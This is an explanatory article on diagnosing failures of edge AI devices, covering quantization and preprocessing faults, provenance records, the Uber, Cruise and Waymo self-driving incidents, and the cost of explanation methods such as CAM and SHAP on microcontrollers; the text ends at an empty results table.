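# Explanations and provenance records for diagnosing failures of AI on edge devices

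## What is edge AI, and where can it fail?

Edge AI is artificial intelligence whose model runs on or next to the device that uses its output, rather than in a distant data centre. Examples include a camera above a warehouse gate that detects, without a remote server, whether a person is standing underneath, a wrist-worn monitor that classifies the patient's heartbeats on the device, and a drone that steers around trees with no help from the ground. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives four reasons for moving models out of the data centre: response times are predictable, the device keeps working when the network fails, there is no cost for sending continuous video to a cloud service, and sensitive images stay where they were taken.

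The same properties make failures hard to investigate. A company that runs a model in a data centre can usually trace a wrong answer, because the request, the reply and the exact software are on its own machines. If the camera above the gate gives a wrong answer, its operator (the person or organisation that runs a deployed system and must act when it fails) has only whatever the device and its maker recorded, which is sometimes nothing.

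### Three classes of device

A microcontroller is a single-chip computer that runs one program, often without an operating system. A typical one has about 128 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025). RAM is working memory and is erased when the power goes off, while flash stores the program and the model permanently. Machine learning on such chips is called TinyML. The chips vary widely in capacity. The smaller of the two in *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) has 512 bytes of RAM and no circuit for multiplication, while the largest boards Le and colleagues list have 1 MB of RAM.

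These devices use milliwatts of power, sometimes more than a hundred. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small speech model used 5.1 millijoules in 46.2 milliseconds, which is about 110 milliwatts during the computation. A battery lasts because the chip can sleep between computations. Many of these devices have no network connection, and others have a radio that carries a few bytes at a time.

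A single-board computer, such as the Raspberry Pi, is a small, complete computer that runs an operating system, usually Linux. Le and colleagues put the power draw of this tier at 5 to 25 watts, so these boards need a continuous power supply and a heatsink or fan. Their memory is measured in gigabytes, with 1 GB on Google's Coral Dev Board, according to *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (2026), and 8 GB on the Raspberry Pi 5, according to Le and colleagues' survey. Most have Wi-Fi or a network socket, so an engineer can log in remotely and copy files if the site has a network.

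Cars and larger robots carry more powerful computers. These process data from several cameras and other sensors while running several models at once. They have gigabytes of memory and can draw tens to hundreds of watts from the vehicle's battery. They connect to the manufacturer over a mobile network, which has gaps in coverage and far too little capacity to send all the video. Small drones often carry something closer to a single-board computer.

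Memory is a more important difference between the device classes than speed. Le and colleagues report that MobileNetV2, a compact image network that Google designed for phones, needs 1.7 MB of working memory even after compression to 8-bit numbers. A common microcontroller has 320 KB. A model for the smallest class therefore needs more modification before deployment, and each step can introduce a fault.

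### From training to a live sensor

A representative example of Zhang and colleagues' test models is a person detector, a small MobileNet that classifies camera images by whether they contain a person.

The model is first trained on an ordinary server. A developer collects labelled photographs, here from the public collection COCO, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the labels. At this stage the weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers. One forward pass (a single run of the model from input to output) takes about 7.2 million multiply-and-add steps.

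The developer then converts the model for a runtime, the library that executes it on the device. Google describes this process for its runtime LiteRT for Microcontrollers, whose core fits in 16 KB. The developer trains a small model that uses only supported operations, converts it to the LiteRT format, turns the result into an array of bytes for the chip's read-only program memory, and runs it from there. The converted model already differs from the trained one, because converters remove the parts that only training needs and fuse neighbouring operations into one.

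Conversion normally includes quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, usually as 8-bit integers. Such an integer has only 256 possible values, from −128 to 127, so every array of numbers in the network needs a rule that links the integers to real quantities. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the rule that Google's tools still use:

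r = S × (q − Z)

Here r is the real value and q is the stored integer. The scale S is the size of one step, and the zero-point Z is the integer that represents exactly 0. To convert r to q, the software divides r by S, rounds to the nearest integer, adds Z, and replaces any result outside the range −128 to 127 with the nearer limit.

Suppose one layer of the person detector produces values between −1.0 and 4.1 on the sample pictures the developer supplies for calibration. Dividing that span of 5.1 into 255 steps gives S = 0.02, and Z is −78 because 0.02 × (−128 + 78) = −1.0. The value 1.237 divided by 0.02 is 61.85, which rounds to 62, and adding −78 gives −16. Converting −16 back gives 0.02 × (−16 + 78) = 1.24, an error of 0.003. For values inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, which here is 0.01.

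Values outside the range have much larger errors. If an unusual scene drives the same layer to 6.0, the matching integer would be 222, but the device stores 127 instead, which converts back to 4.1. Widening the range makes the rounding coarser. A single outlier calibration picture that pushes the layer to 50 would raise S to 0.2, and every value between 1.1 and 1.3 would then become 1.2. In *ML-EXRAY*, the paper that introduced a debugging tool of that name, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) warn that too few calibration samples cause ordinary values to be clipped and that an outlier makes them less precise.

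The chip never needs to convert back to real numbers between layers. If the subscripts 1, 2 and 3 stand for a layer's weights, inputs and outputs, substituting the rule into an ordinary sum of products gives

q₃ = Z₃ + M × Σ (q₁ − Z₁)(q₂ − Z₂), with M = S₁S₂ / S₃

The converter computes the constant M in advance, so one wrong scale can corrupt everything computed after that layer, even if every weight is intact. Jacob and colleagues found that quantizing after training works well enough for large networks but significantly reduces the accuracy of small ones. They name two common causes: weight ranges that differ more than a hundredfold between channels of the same layer, and outlier weights that leave too little precision for the others. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* now gives each output channel of a convolution its own scale, which addresses the first problem, but an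 outlier can still reduce the precision of the other weights in its channel.

The next step is to package the model. In the worked example in Intel's *TinyML Applications in Altera FPGAs Using LiteRT for Microcontrollers* (2025), the model becomes a 660,296-byte array in the source code, and the compiler builds it into the application. The person detector is smaller, at 300.6 KB, and takes up nearly a third of the 1 MB of flash on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, one of Zhang and colleagues' boards. It does not run on another of their boards, which has the same amount of flash but only 128 KB of RAM. The packaged model is part of the firmware, the program that the maker writes into the chip, and is no longer a separate file. Unless someone also put a version number in the firmware, it is not easy to tell later which model a device contains.

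Finally, an installer mounts the device, which now processes live pictures instead of the test set. Qiu and colleagues describe how an image classification app captures each image, extracts the colour channels, resizes the picture, converts the pixels to the numerical form the model expects, runs the forward pass and reports the class with the highest score. The steps between capture and the forward pass are called preprocessing. The app developer usually has to write the preprocessing code from scratch, and it must process images exactly as the training code did.

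The *deployed build* is the exact combination of converted model, preprocessing code, runtime, firmware and settings on one device. Builds that share a model can still perform very differently. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same speech model on the same board, a pass took 488 milliseconds in plain C code and 46 milliseconds with optimised routines from the chip designer Arm.

### Where a fault can enter

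The table lists ways the person detector can fail, starting with its data and ending with the people around it. The examples are invented, but several match faults engineers have found in real products.

| Place | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Training data | Hardly any photographs show people in dark winter coats |
| Trained model | The network has learned to rely on floor markings that often appeared next to people |
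| Conversion, including quantization | A freak calibration picture stretches a scale and blurs ordinary values |
| Preprocessing | The code supplies pixels from 0 to 1 where the model expects −1 to 1 |
| Runtime code | An optimised routine computes one layer wrongly, or too slowly |
| Sensor | Dirt covers part of the lens, or a replacement camera processes colour differently |
| Changed surroundings | The site installs new lamps, or snow covers the yard |
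| Surrounding software | The gate controller ignores a warning that lasts for only one frame |
| Human use | An installer mounts the camera sideways, or staff switch the warning off |

The root cause of a failure is the earliest fault in the chain whose removal would have prevented it. It often occurs at an earlier stage than the symptom. When a device misses a person, for example, the model appears to be at fault even if the cause was the photographs, the pixel range or the lens. Qiu and colleagues point out that several faults can be present at once.

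### Why diagnosis is harder than in a data centre

Many of these faults raise no error, so an operator who watches only for crashes will miss them. For example, a model that receives pixels on the wrong scale processes a washed-out picture but still gets many answers right. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, this mistake alone reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 20%.

The input that caused a failure may also last only a fraction of a second. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) describes two photographs of a water bottle, taken about a second apart with a phone that nobody touched. The pictures looked identical, yet the same network labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Without the original frame, an investigator who photographs the scene again may never reproduce the error.

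Keeping or sending that frame is often difficult. *DEBUG-HD* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024), which proposes diagnosis on the device itself, lists the obstacles for TinyML: no cloud connection, privacy rules that may forbid sending raw sensor data, and uses such as patient monitoring, where the device cannot stop running to be examined.

Hardware also varies. Cidon and colleagues had five phone models photograph the same images on a screen in a darkened room, for one fixed network to label. Accuracy hardly differed between phones, at 59 to 64%, but for 14 to 17% of images the network labeled at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. Much of the divergence came from image compression and from the processing that turns raw sensor data into a picture. They found no evidence that processors or operating systems contributed much, but testing one network on five phones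 is not enough to settle that. Qiu and colleagues later traced useless outputs from some quantized models to faulty routines in the runtime, and Google warns hardware makers that small departures from its specification produce results that do not match bit for bit.

Edge AI can also fail because the team that trains the model for accuracy is separate from the team that builds the product, which cares about speed and battery life. Qiu and colleagues report that information about design choices made in training gets lost in the handover, and that the product team may not have every version of the model to compare against. Debugging the resulting faults could take weeks or months.

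### Explanation, log and provenance record

Three kinds of evidence can help diagnose a failure, and people easily confuse them. An explanation describes why the model produced a particular output from a particular input. *Explainability and Interpretability Concepts for Edge AI Systems* (Vermesan, Piuri and colleagues) likewise ties explainability to the reasons for a specific decision. A run-time log records the device's inputs, outputs and state while it operates. A provenance record covers where the model came from: data, code, training run, conversion, versions, and who changed what.

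Imagine that the warehouse gate closes on a worker in a dark coat. The camera saved the raw frame, which clearly shows the worker. The cause is a firmware update two days earlier, in which a contractor rewrote the preprocessing and got the pixel range wrong, so black now reaches the model as mid-grey.

An engineer first produces an explanation, a heat map that scores each part of the picture by its influence on the answer. The bright door frame scores high and the worker close to zero. The map shows that the model gave the worker almost no weight, but it doesn't show why, because it would look much the same if the training photographs had lacked dark coats. If the engineer computes the map on a workstation with the original, correct preprocessing, the model may well find the worker, and the map then explains a forward pass that never took place on the device at the gate.

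The log has one line per pass. At 06:40 the score for "person" was 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5, so the camera sent "clear" to the gate. The gate controller responded correctly to that signal, so it was not at fault. Earlier in the log, the average brightness of the pictures entering the model jumped at 02:10 on Tuesday and stayed high, even at night. A new lamp, a failing sensor or new code could each explain the jump.

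The provenance record shows the engineer that build 1.4 replaced build 1.3 on Tuesday morning. Both builds use the same model and quantization constants, and they differ only in the contractor's preprocessing file. The record doesn't show what the camera did on Thursday or whether the new file did any harm.

The timing makes the file the most likely cause, and the engineer can test this by replaying the stored raw frame through both builds. If 1.3 reports a person and 1.4 does not, the preprocessing change is the root cause. If the camera had discarded the frame, as a device with 1 MB of flash might need to, someone would have to recreate the scene by standing under the gate in a dark coat.

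## Why do operators need to understand a failure quickly?

Operators have to make several decisions about a failure before anyone has finished investigating it. They have to make the most urgent ones with the least understanding of what went wrong.

| Time available | Decision | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Take over, stop the device or let it continue | That something is wrong, and which action is safe now |
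| Hours | Ground the fleet, return to an earlier build or carry on | Whether other devices can fail in the same way |
| Days | What to tell authorities and the public | What the device did, in order, and what is still unknown |
| Weeks | Repair or recall the product, and return it to service | The root cause, and a test that would expose a failed repair |

Three failures of self-driving cars show how operators made these decisions. The cars recorded far more than a warehouse camera could, so a lack of data was rarely the problem.

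### Seconds: take over, stop or continue

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and the car was going 44 mph (71 km/h).

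| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
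| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's class and past positions to predict its path. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the past positions. It repeatedly reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, each time treating her as a new object with no history. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

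The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, and the person in the driver's seat heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop, even if the brakes reach full force instantly. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so the software would have had to be right at least that long before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late for a full stop.

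The safety driver, whose job was to take over, had a clear view of the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds but was looking down towards her phone, where a television show was streaming. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

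In those seconds, she needed a reason to look up, and an explanation of the discarded positions would not have given her one. Repeated changes in an object's class suggest that the software cannot identify it, and the car's records contain about four seconds of such changes. An alert based on them might have helped, but it would also have sounded for harmless objects, and Uber was already worried about false alarms.

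Even an attentive person can make the wrong decision. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", which cancelled the stop, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

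A message to such a person should probably describe both the context of the failure and what the system did beforehand. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) asked people without technical training to diagnose failures of a household robot that picks up and places objects. Of the several kinds of hand-written explanation they compared, those with both elements best helped people identify the failure and its remedy. In a second study, explanations generated by a model worked about as well, even in an office setting that was new to the model. For the warehouse camera, an equivalent message might be "No person detected, but the picture has been unusually bright since Tuesday's update." But a household robot can wait while someone reads, so the result applies better to recovery over several minutes than to a takeover at 44 mph.

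Often nobody is watching a small device, so the engineers who programmed it decided months earlier how it would respond. They can only plan for situations that the device recognises. Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had programmed a response to collisions.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. To avoid her, the car needed to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, about when she landed in its lane. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

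The car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second before moving off again and dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The software chose its response partly by where the car had been hit. A frontal impact with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car pull over to the outermost lane. To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The woman was lying on the road, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the tracked position was wrong and the software registered a side impact.

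The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error made the software treat the spot as unacceptable. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have felt an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

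### Hours: ground the fleet or carry on

Once the immediate danger is over, the operator has to decide what to do about its other devices. Uber's other Volvo test cars ran the same system as the one in Tempe. Uber stopped all testing on public roads on 19 March, the day after the crash and long before anyone had established the cause. It resumed nine months later, on 20 December.

Cruise kept its cars on the road even though its staff quickly learned what had happened. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the night from more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people. Within minutes of the collision at about 9:29 pm, Cruise had a 14-second clip that ended before the car moved off again. A 45-second recording from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 am. Staff weren't notified until 6:28 am, more than four hours later, because Cruise's system alerted them only when all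 the data from the car had uploaded.

An engineer worked out sooner, from data held by the remote-assistance centre, that the car had moved forward with the pedestrian underneath. He posted this in the company's crisis channel at 3:45 am, and staff discussed it at the 6:00 am crisis meeting, which more than 100 people attended.

At 12:40 pm, about 15 hours after the collision, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect pedestrians underneath them or beyond the area right next to them. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an extremely rare event.

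That record was a weak basis for the decision. According to the report, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. With one event, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true injury rate runs from about one in 200 million miles to about one in 900,000. The injury rate also doesn't measure the chance that a car would drive on with someone underneath after another collision. To estimate that chance, Cruise needed to know why the software had registered a side impact and how often its sensors would lose track of a person in the same way.

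Operators can sometimes restrict a system only partly, but this also depends on a diagnosis. After Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to suspend driving just for the hours when school buses were operating. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers and none of the incidents had involved a collision.

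In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations when its software is proven to break traffic rules. The school district could request a narrow restriction because everyone knew which situation caused the violations, and Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. An operator that knows only that a device has failed has to choose between stopping all its devices and accepting the risk.

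### Days: tell authorities and the public what happened

Regulators may require a first report within a day, while the operator is still collecting evidence. That report can therefore be wrong, and an operator that has published it may be reluctant to change it.

At 12:16 am, less than three hours after the collision, Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters stating that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They did not yet know that this was false. By 6:45 am senior leaders knew, and they discussed whether to correct the company's public statement. One participant told Quinn Emanuel that they left the statement unchanged because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Staff continued to give reporters the false line that afternoon, and Cruise did not delete it from its prepared answers until 13 October.

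The briefings for officials also went badly. Notes from a preparation meeting show that a Cruise lawyer considered the dragging the biggest issue. At 10:30 am, Cruise staff met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection. They did not mention the dragging, because they had planned to show the video and wait for questions. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the movement and the dragging.

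An earlier diagnosis might have prevented the false account given to reporters. It would not have changed the briefings, because more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging before the briefings took place. Operators therefore need both a fast way to diagnose failures and a rule for who reports new findings to whom.

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its lawyers did not interview the regulators. The lawyers found no proof that staff had intended to mislead anyone. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre at Stanford University, criticised the heavy redaction of Exponent's analysis, which prevents outsiders from checking much of the technical explanation.

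### Weeks: repair the fault and check the repair

Uber could target its repair because investigators had found how the failure happened. By December 2018, its software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay and stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

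Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. This is a good test of a repair because it recreates the situation that caused the failure. But Uber was testing its own software, and one reconstructed scene does not show how the car would handle a different pedestrian. Volvo tested its braking system more broadly by varying the woman's speed and angle in simulation. The system avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

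Waymo's repair was less conclusive. NHTSA opened an evaluation after a media report showed one of the company's cars passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. School Bus Fleet reports that the district replied that five more violations had occurred since the letter. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). A recall of self-driving cars can consist entirely of a software update, and Waymo had already installed this one.

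Some of the five violations may have involved cars that still had the old software, because the district's letter is dated 20 November and Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the fleet on 17 November. The violations therefore don't establish whether the update worked. Later incidents are stronger evidence. The Austin case with the remote agent happened in January 2026, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another incident on 25 March.

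On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, citing the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Violations continued, but the filing is not a finding that the repair failed, and the public version does not show the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

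Most of the violations came after the update, but this does not show that the cars got worse or failed to improve. The period after the update was longer than the part of the school year before it, and the number of cars, the number of buses they met and the school districts' reporting may all have changed. Only a rate, such as violations per thousand encounters with a stopped bus, would show whether the update helped. Lung and Carlson (2026) write in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo told reporters its performance had "meaningfully improved", but they give no such rate.

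The incidents may also have different causes. In the January case, the car stopped and a person gave it the wrong answer. Better recognition of flashing lights could have helped only if it had removed the car's need to ask. An operator that treats every passed bus as the same fault could conclude that its software repair had failed, when it needs to change the agents' training, the picture they see or the wording of the question.

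### Can the operator stop first and explain later?

One objection is that an operator can stop a faulty device, or roll it back to its previous build, without knowing why it failed. Uber stopped its tests within a day and investigated afterwards. At the warehouse, staff could hold the gate open and reinstall build 1.3 before anyone had looked at the contractor's code. If stopping a device is safe and causes little disruption, waiting for an explanation would only prolong the danger.

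Operators rarely need to know the root cause for a first response, but stopping and rolling back both depend on a correct judgement of the situation. After a collision, a Cruise car injured a woman further during a manoeuvre meant to take it out of traffic, because its software had located her incorrectly. Stopping can also create a hazard. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars froze during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 and blocked other traffic. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air, and a patient monitor that shuts down leaves the patient unobserved.

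Rolling back to an earlier build works only if that build lacks the fault. It would help at the warehouse, where the error arrived with build 1.4. If dirt on the lens were the cause, build 1.3 would miss the same worker, and staff might trust the gate again, believing they had fixed it. The operator therefore needs to know, at least roughly, whether the failures began with the update.

A hasty restart can also destroy the evidence needed to diagnose the failure. If the camera keeps its recent frames in RAM, cutting the power erases them, so staff should hold the gate open and copy the frames and the log before they reinstall anything.

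## Which explanations can a small device compute, and which must be computed elsewhere?

The warehouse camera can compute only a few kinds of explanation itself, but a workstation can compute almost any kind once an engineer has copied the frame off the camera. Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain an answer the model has already given. They usually produce a feature attribution, which is a score for each part of the input. For a picture, the scores form a heat map like the engineer's in the warehouse example.

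The time and energy needed to compute an explanation depend mainly on how many forward passes the method uses. On a device that takes 100 milliseconds per pass, 1,000 passes take 100 seconds, and a chip that runs a single program cannot monitor the gate during that time. The passes also drain the battery. The speech model that Zhang and colleagues measured used 5.1 millijoules per pass, so 1,000 passes would use 5.1 joules, as much energy as classifying 1,000 new sounds. Even if a method is fast enough, a microcontroller may still be unable to run it because it lacks the necessary memory or access to the model's internals.

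### Methods that use the model's internals

Class activation mapping (CAM) is the cheapest way to get a heat map from an image network. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, if they end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, called channels, and each channel shows where one learned pattern occurs. The network averages each grid to a single number, multiplies that number by a weight for the class, and adds up the results. CAM skips the averaging and computes the weighted sum separately for every cell (x, y):

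M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(x, y)

Here Aₖ(x, y) is the value of channel k in that cell, and wₖ is the weight that connects channel k to the class. Suppose one channel responds to legs and has a weight of 2.0, and another responds to floor markings and has a weight of −0.4. If their values in a cell are 0.9 and 0.5, then M for that cell is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Apart from a constant, the average of M over all cells is the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the cells. Computing M requires only the model's weights and the channel values from the ordinary forward pass.

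The map is coarse because MobileNets shrink the picture 32-fold in each direction before the last layer. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid, and one of 96 × 96 pixels becomes a 3 × 3 grid. A 3 × 3 map can show that the model responded to something on the left of the gate, but not whether it was a coat or the door frame beside it.

Gradient saliency gives a score to every pixel. It measures how strongly the class score f would change if one input value xᵢ changed slightly:

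Rᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

Gradient-based explanations require a backward pass, which works through the layers from output to input and takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Microcontroller runtimes generally lack the code for it because converters remove anything used only for training.

Grad-CAM uses gradients to extend CAM to networks with other endings. In place of the weight wₖ it uses αₖ, the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ(x, y) over all the cells of channel k, and it sets negative results to zero:

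M(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(x, y))

In a network with the simple ending described above, αₖ is wₖ divided by the number of cells, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, but with its negative values set to zero. The backward pass is short because it stops at the last convolutional layer.

A gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters. Once a picture clearly shows a person, for example, making the legs a little clearer hardly raises the score. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input x′, such as a black picture, to the actual input x. Siddique, Khalil and Hoque (2025), in *ApproXAI*, give the formula as

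IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at points along the path. With 50 points, an explanation takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

LIME works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. RISE covers a picture with random masks, runs the model on each masked version, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the model gave that version. In the resulting map, pixels that were visible when the score was high appear bright. RISE usually needs thousands of passes through the model.

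SHAP is a family of methods based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players here are the M input features, and f(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S have their real values and the others have baseline values. The score of feature i is its average effect over all sets S that do not contain it:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

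Suppose a cold-room alarm uses temperature and humidity. Its score is 0.1 when both are at their baseline values, 0.4 when only temperature takes its real value, 0.2 when only humidity does, and 0.9 when both do. Temperature adds 0.3 on its own and 0.7 when humidity is already included, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Humidity adds 0.1 on its own and 0.5 when temperature is already included, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

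Two features need four model outputs, one for each possible set of features, but 39 features would need 2³⁹, about 550 billion. In practice, software samples some of these sets or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, put the number of model evaluations for LIME and SHAP at more than 1,000 per explanation.

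### Models that people can read directly

A decision tree needs no post-hoc method. It reaches its answer through a series of comparisons, such as "packet rate above 500?", and the device can record the branches taken using almost no extra resources. This record is exact because the tree computes its answer entirely through those comparisons. A short list of rules works the same way.

A readable model can be almost as accurate as a more complex one. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained several models to recognise attacks in the network traffic of connected devices, using 39 measurements per record. A single decision tree scored 0.9854 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, while the best model, an ensemble of 300 trees, scored 0.9856. The single tree took up about 0.5 MB and had at most 20 levels, so no path contains more than 20 comparisons. An engineer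 can follow one path, although hardly anyone could read the whole tree. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, is simpler and took up less than 4 kB, but it mistook 31% of harmless records for attacks, compared with 1% for the tree.

These results apply to tables of measurements. A tree that compares individual pixels would fail if the camera moved slightly, so small trees and rules suit vibration, temperature or network data better than pictures.

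TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for ensembles with too many trees to read. It calculates Shapley values from the trees' branches, without running the model repeatedly on different sets of features.

The last column of this table is a rough judgement, since few people have timed these methods on the smallest chips.

| Method | Work beyond the original forward pass | Extra memory | Access to the model | Smallest realistic device |
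|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree or rules | None | A few bytes for the path | Complete | Microcontroller |
| CAM | One weighted sum | Tens of kilobytes or less | Last-layer values and weights | Microcontroller |
| Grad-CAM | Short backward pass | Last-layer values and gradients | Last layers | Microcontroller with custom code |
| Gradient saliency | One backward pass | From a few kilobytes to every layer's output | All weights | Microcontroller with custom code, at best |
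| Integrated gradients | Dozens of forward and backward passes | As for saliency, plus a running total | All weights | Single-board computer |
| LIME, sampled SHAP | About 1,000 forward passes or more | Samples and their results | None | Single-board computer, if it can wait |
| RISE | Thousands of forward passes | One running total per pixel | None | Server |
| TreeSHAP | A calculation over every tree | Small | Tree structure | Depends on the number and depth of trees |

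### Fitting a class activation map into 512 kB

Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, calculated whether CAM would fit on a microcontroller with 512 kB of SRAM, the type of RAM that such chips contain. They set aside 64 kB for the system, 64 kB for the program's temporary data and 200 kB for the model:

512 − 64 − 64 − 200 = 184 kB

They estimate that CAM needs 27.6 kB, or 15% of the remaining memory. This matches the size of the last convolutional layer's output in their network, MobileNetV3-Small, where 7 × 7 cells in 576 channels take up 28,224 bytes at one byte per value. The network produces these values anyway, so the runtime only has to keep them in memory until the device has calculated the map. For that, the developer usually has to declare the layer as an additional output when converting the model. After a failure,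 this is possible only if the operator can update the device.

The 200 kB for the model is probably too little. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 147 kB, and the first layer of MobileNetV3-Small turns it into another 196 kB of values. A runtime that holds both at once would leave only 41 kB free. CAM would still fit and might need no additional memory, because it runs at the end of the pass, when the space used by the early layers is free again. But Dehghani and colleagues assumed this budget and did not measure it on a chip.

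They also trained the network on 7,010 images of skin lesions in seven categories and used another 2,004 to compare the quality of the maps under 67 settings of CAM and its simpler variants. Some variants shrink the map, some keep only the cells above a threshold, and others keep only the cells with the highest values.

Deletion and insertion tests measured fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. The software divided each picture into 196 patches and ranked them by brightness on the heat map. The deletion test replaced the patches with blurred versions, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the class score at each of 20 steps. If the map has found the parts the model relied on, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test started with the blurred picture and restored the highest-ranked patches first, so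 a good map makes the score rise quickly and the area is large.

| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Combined fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
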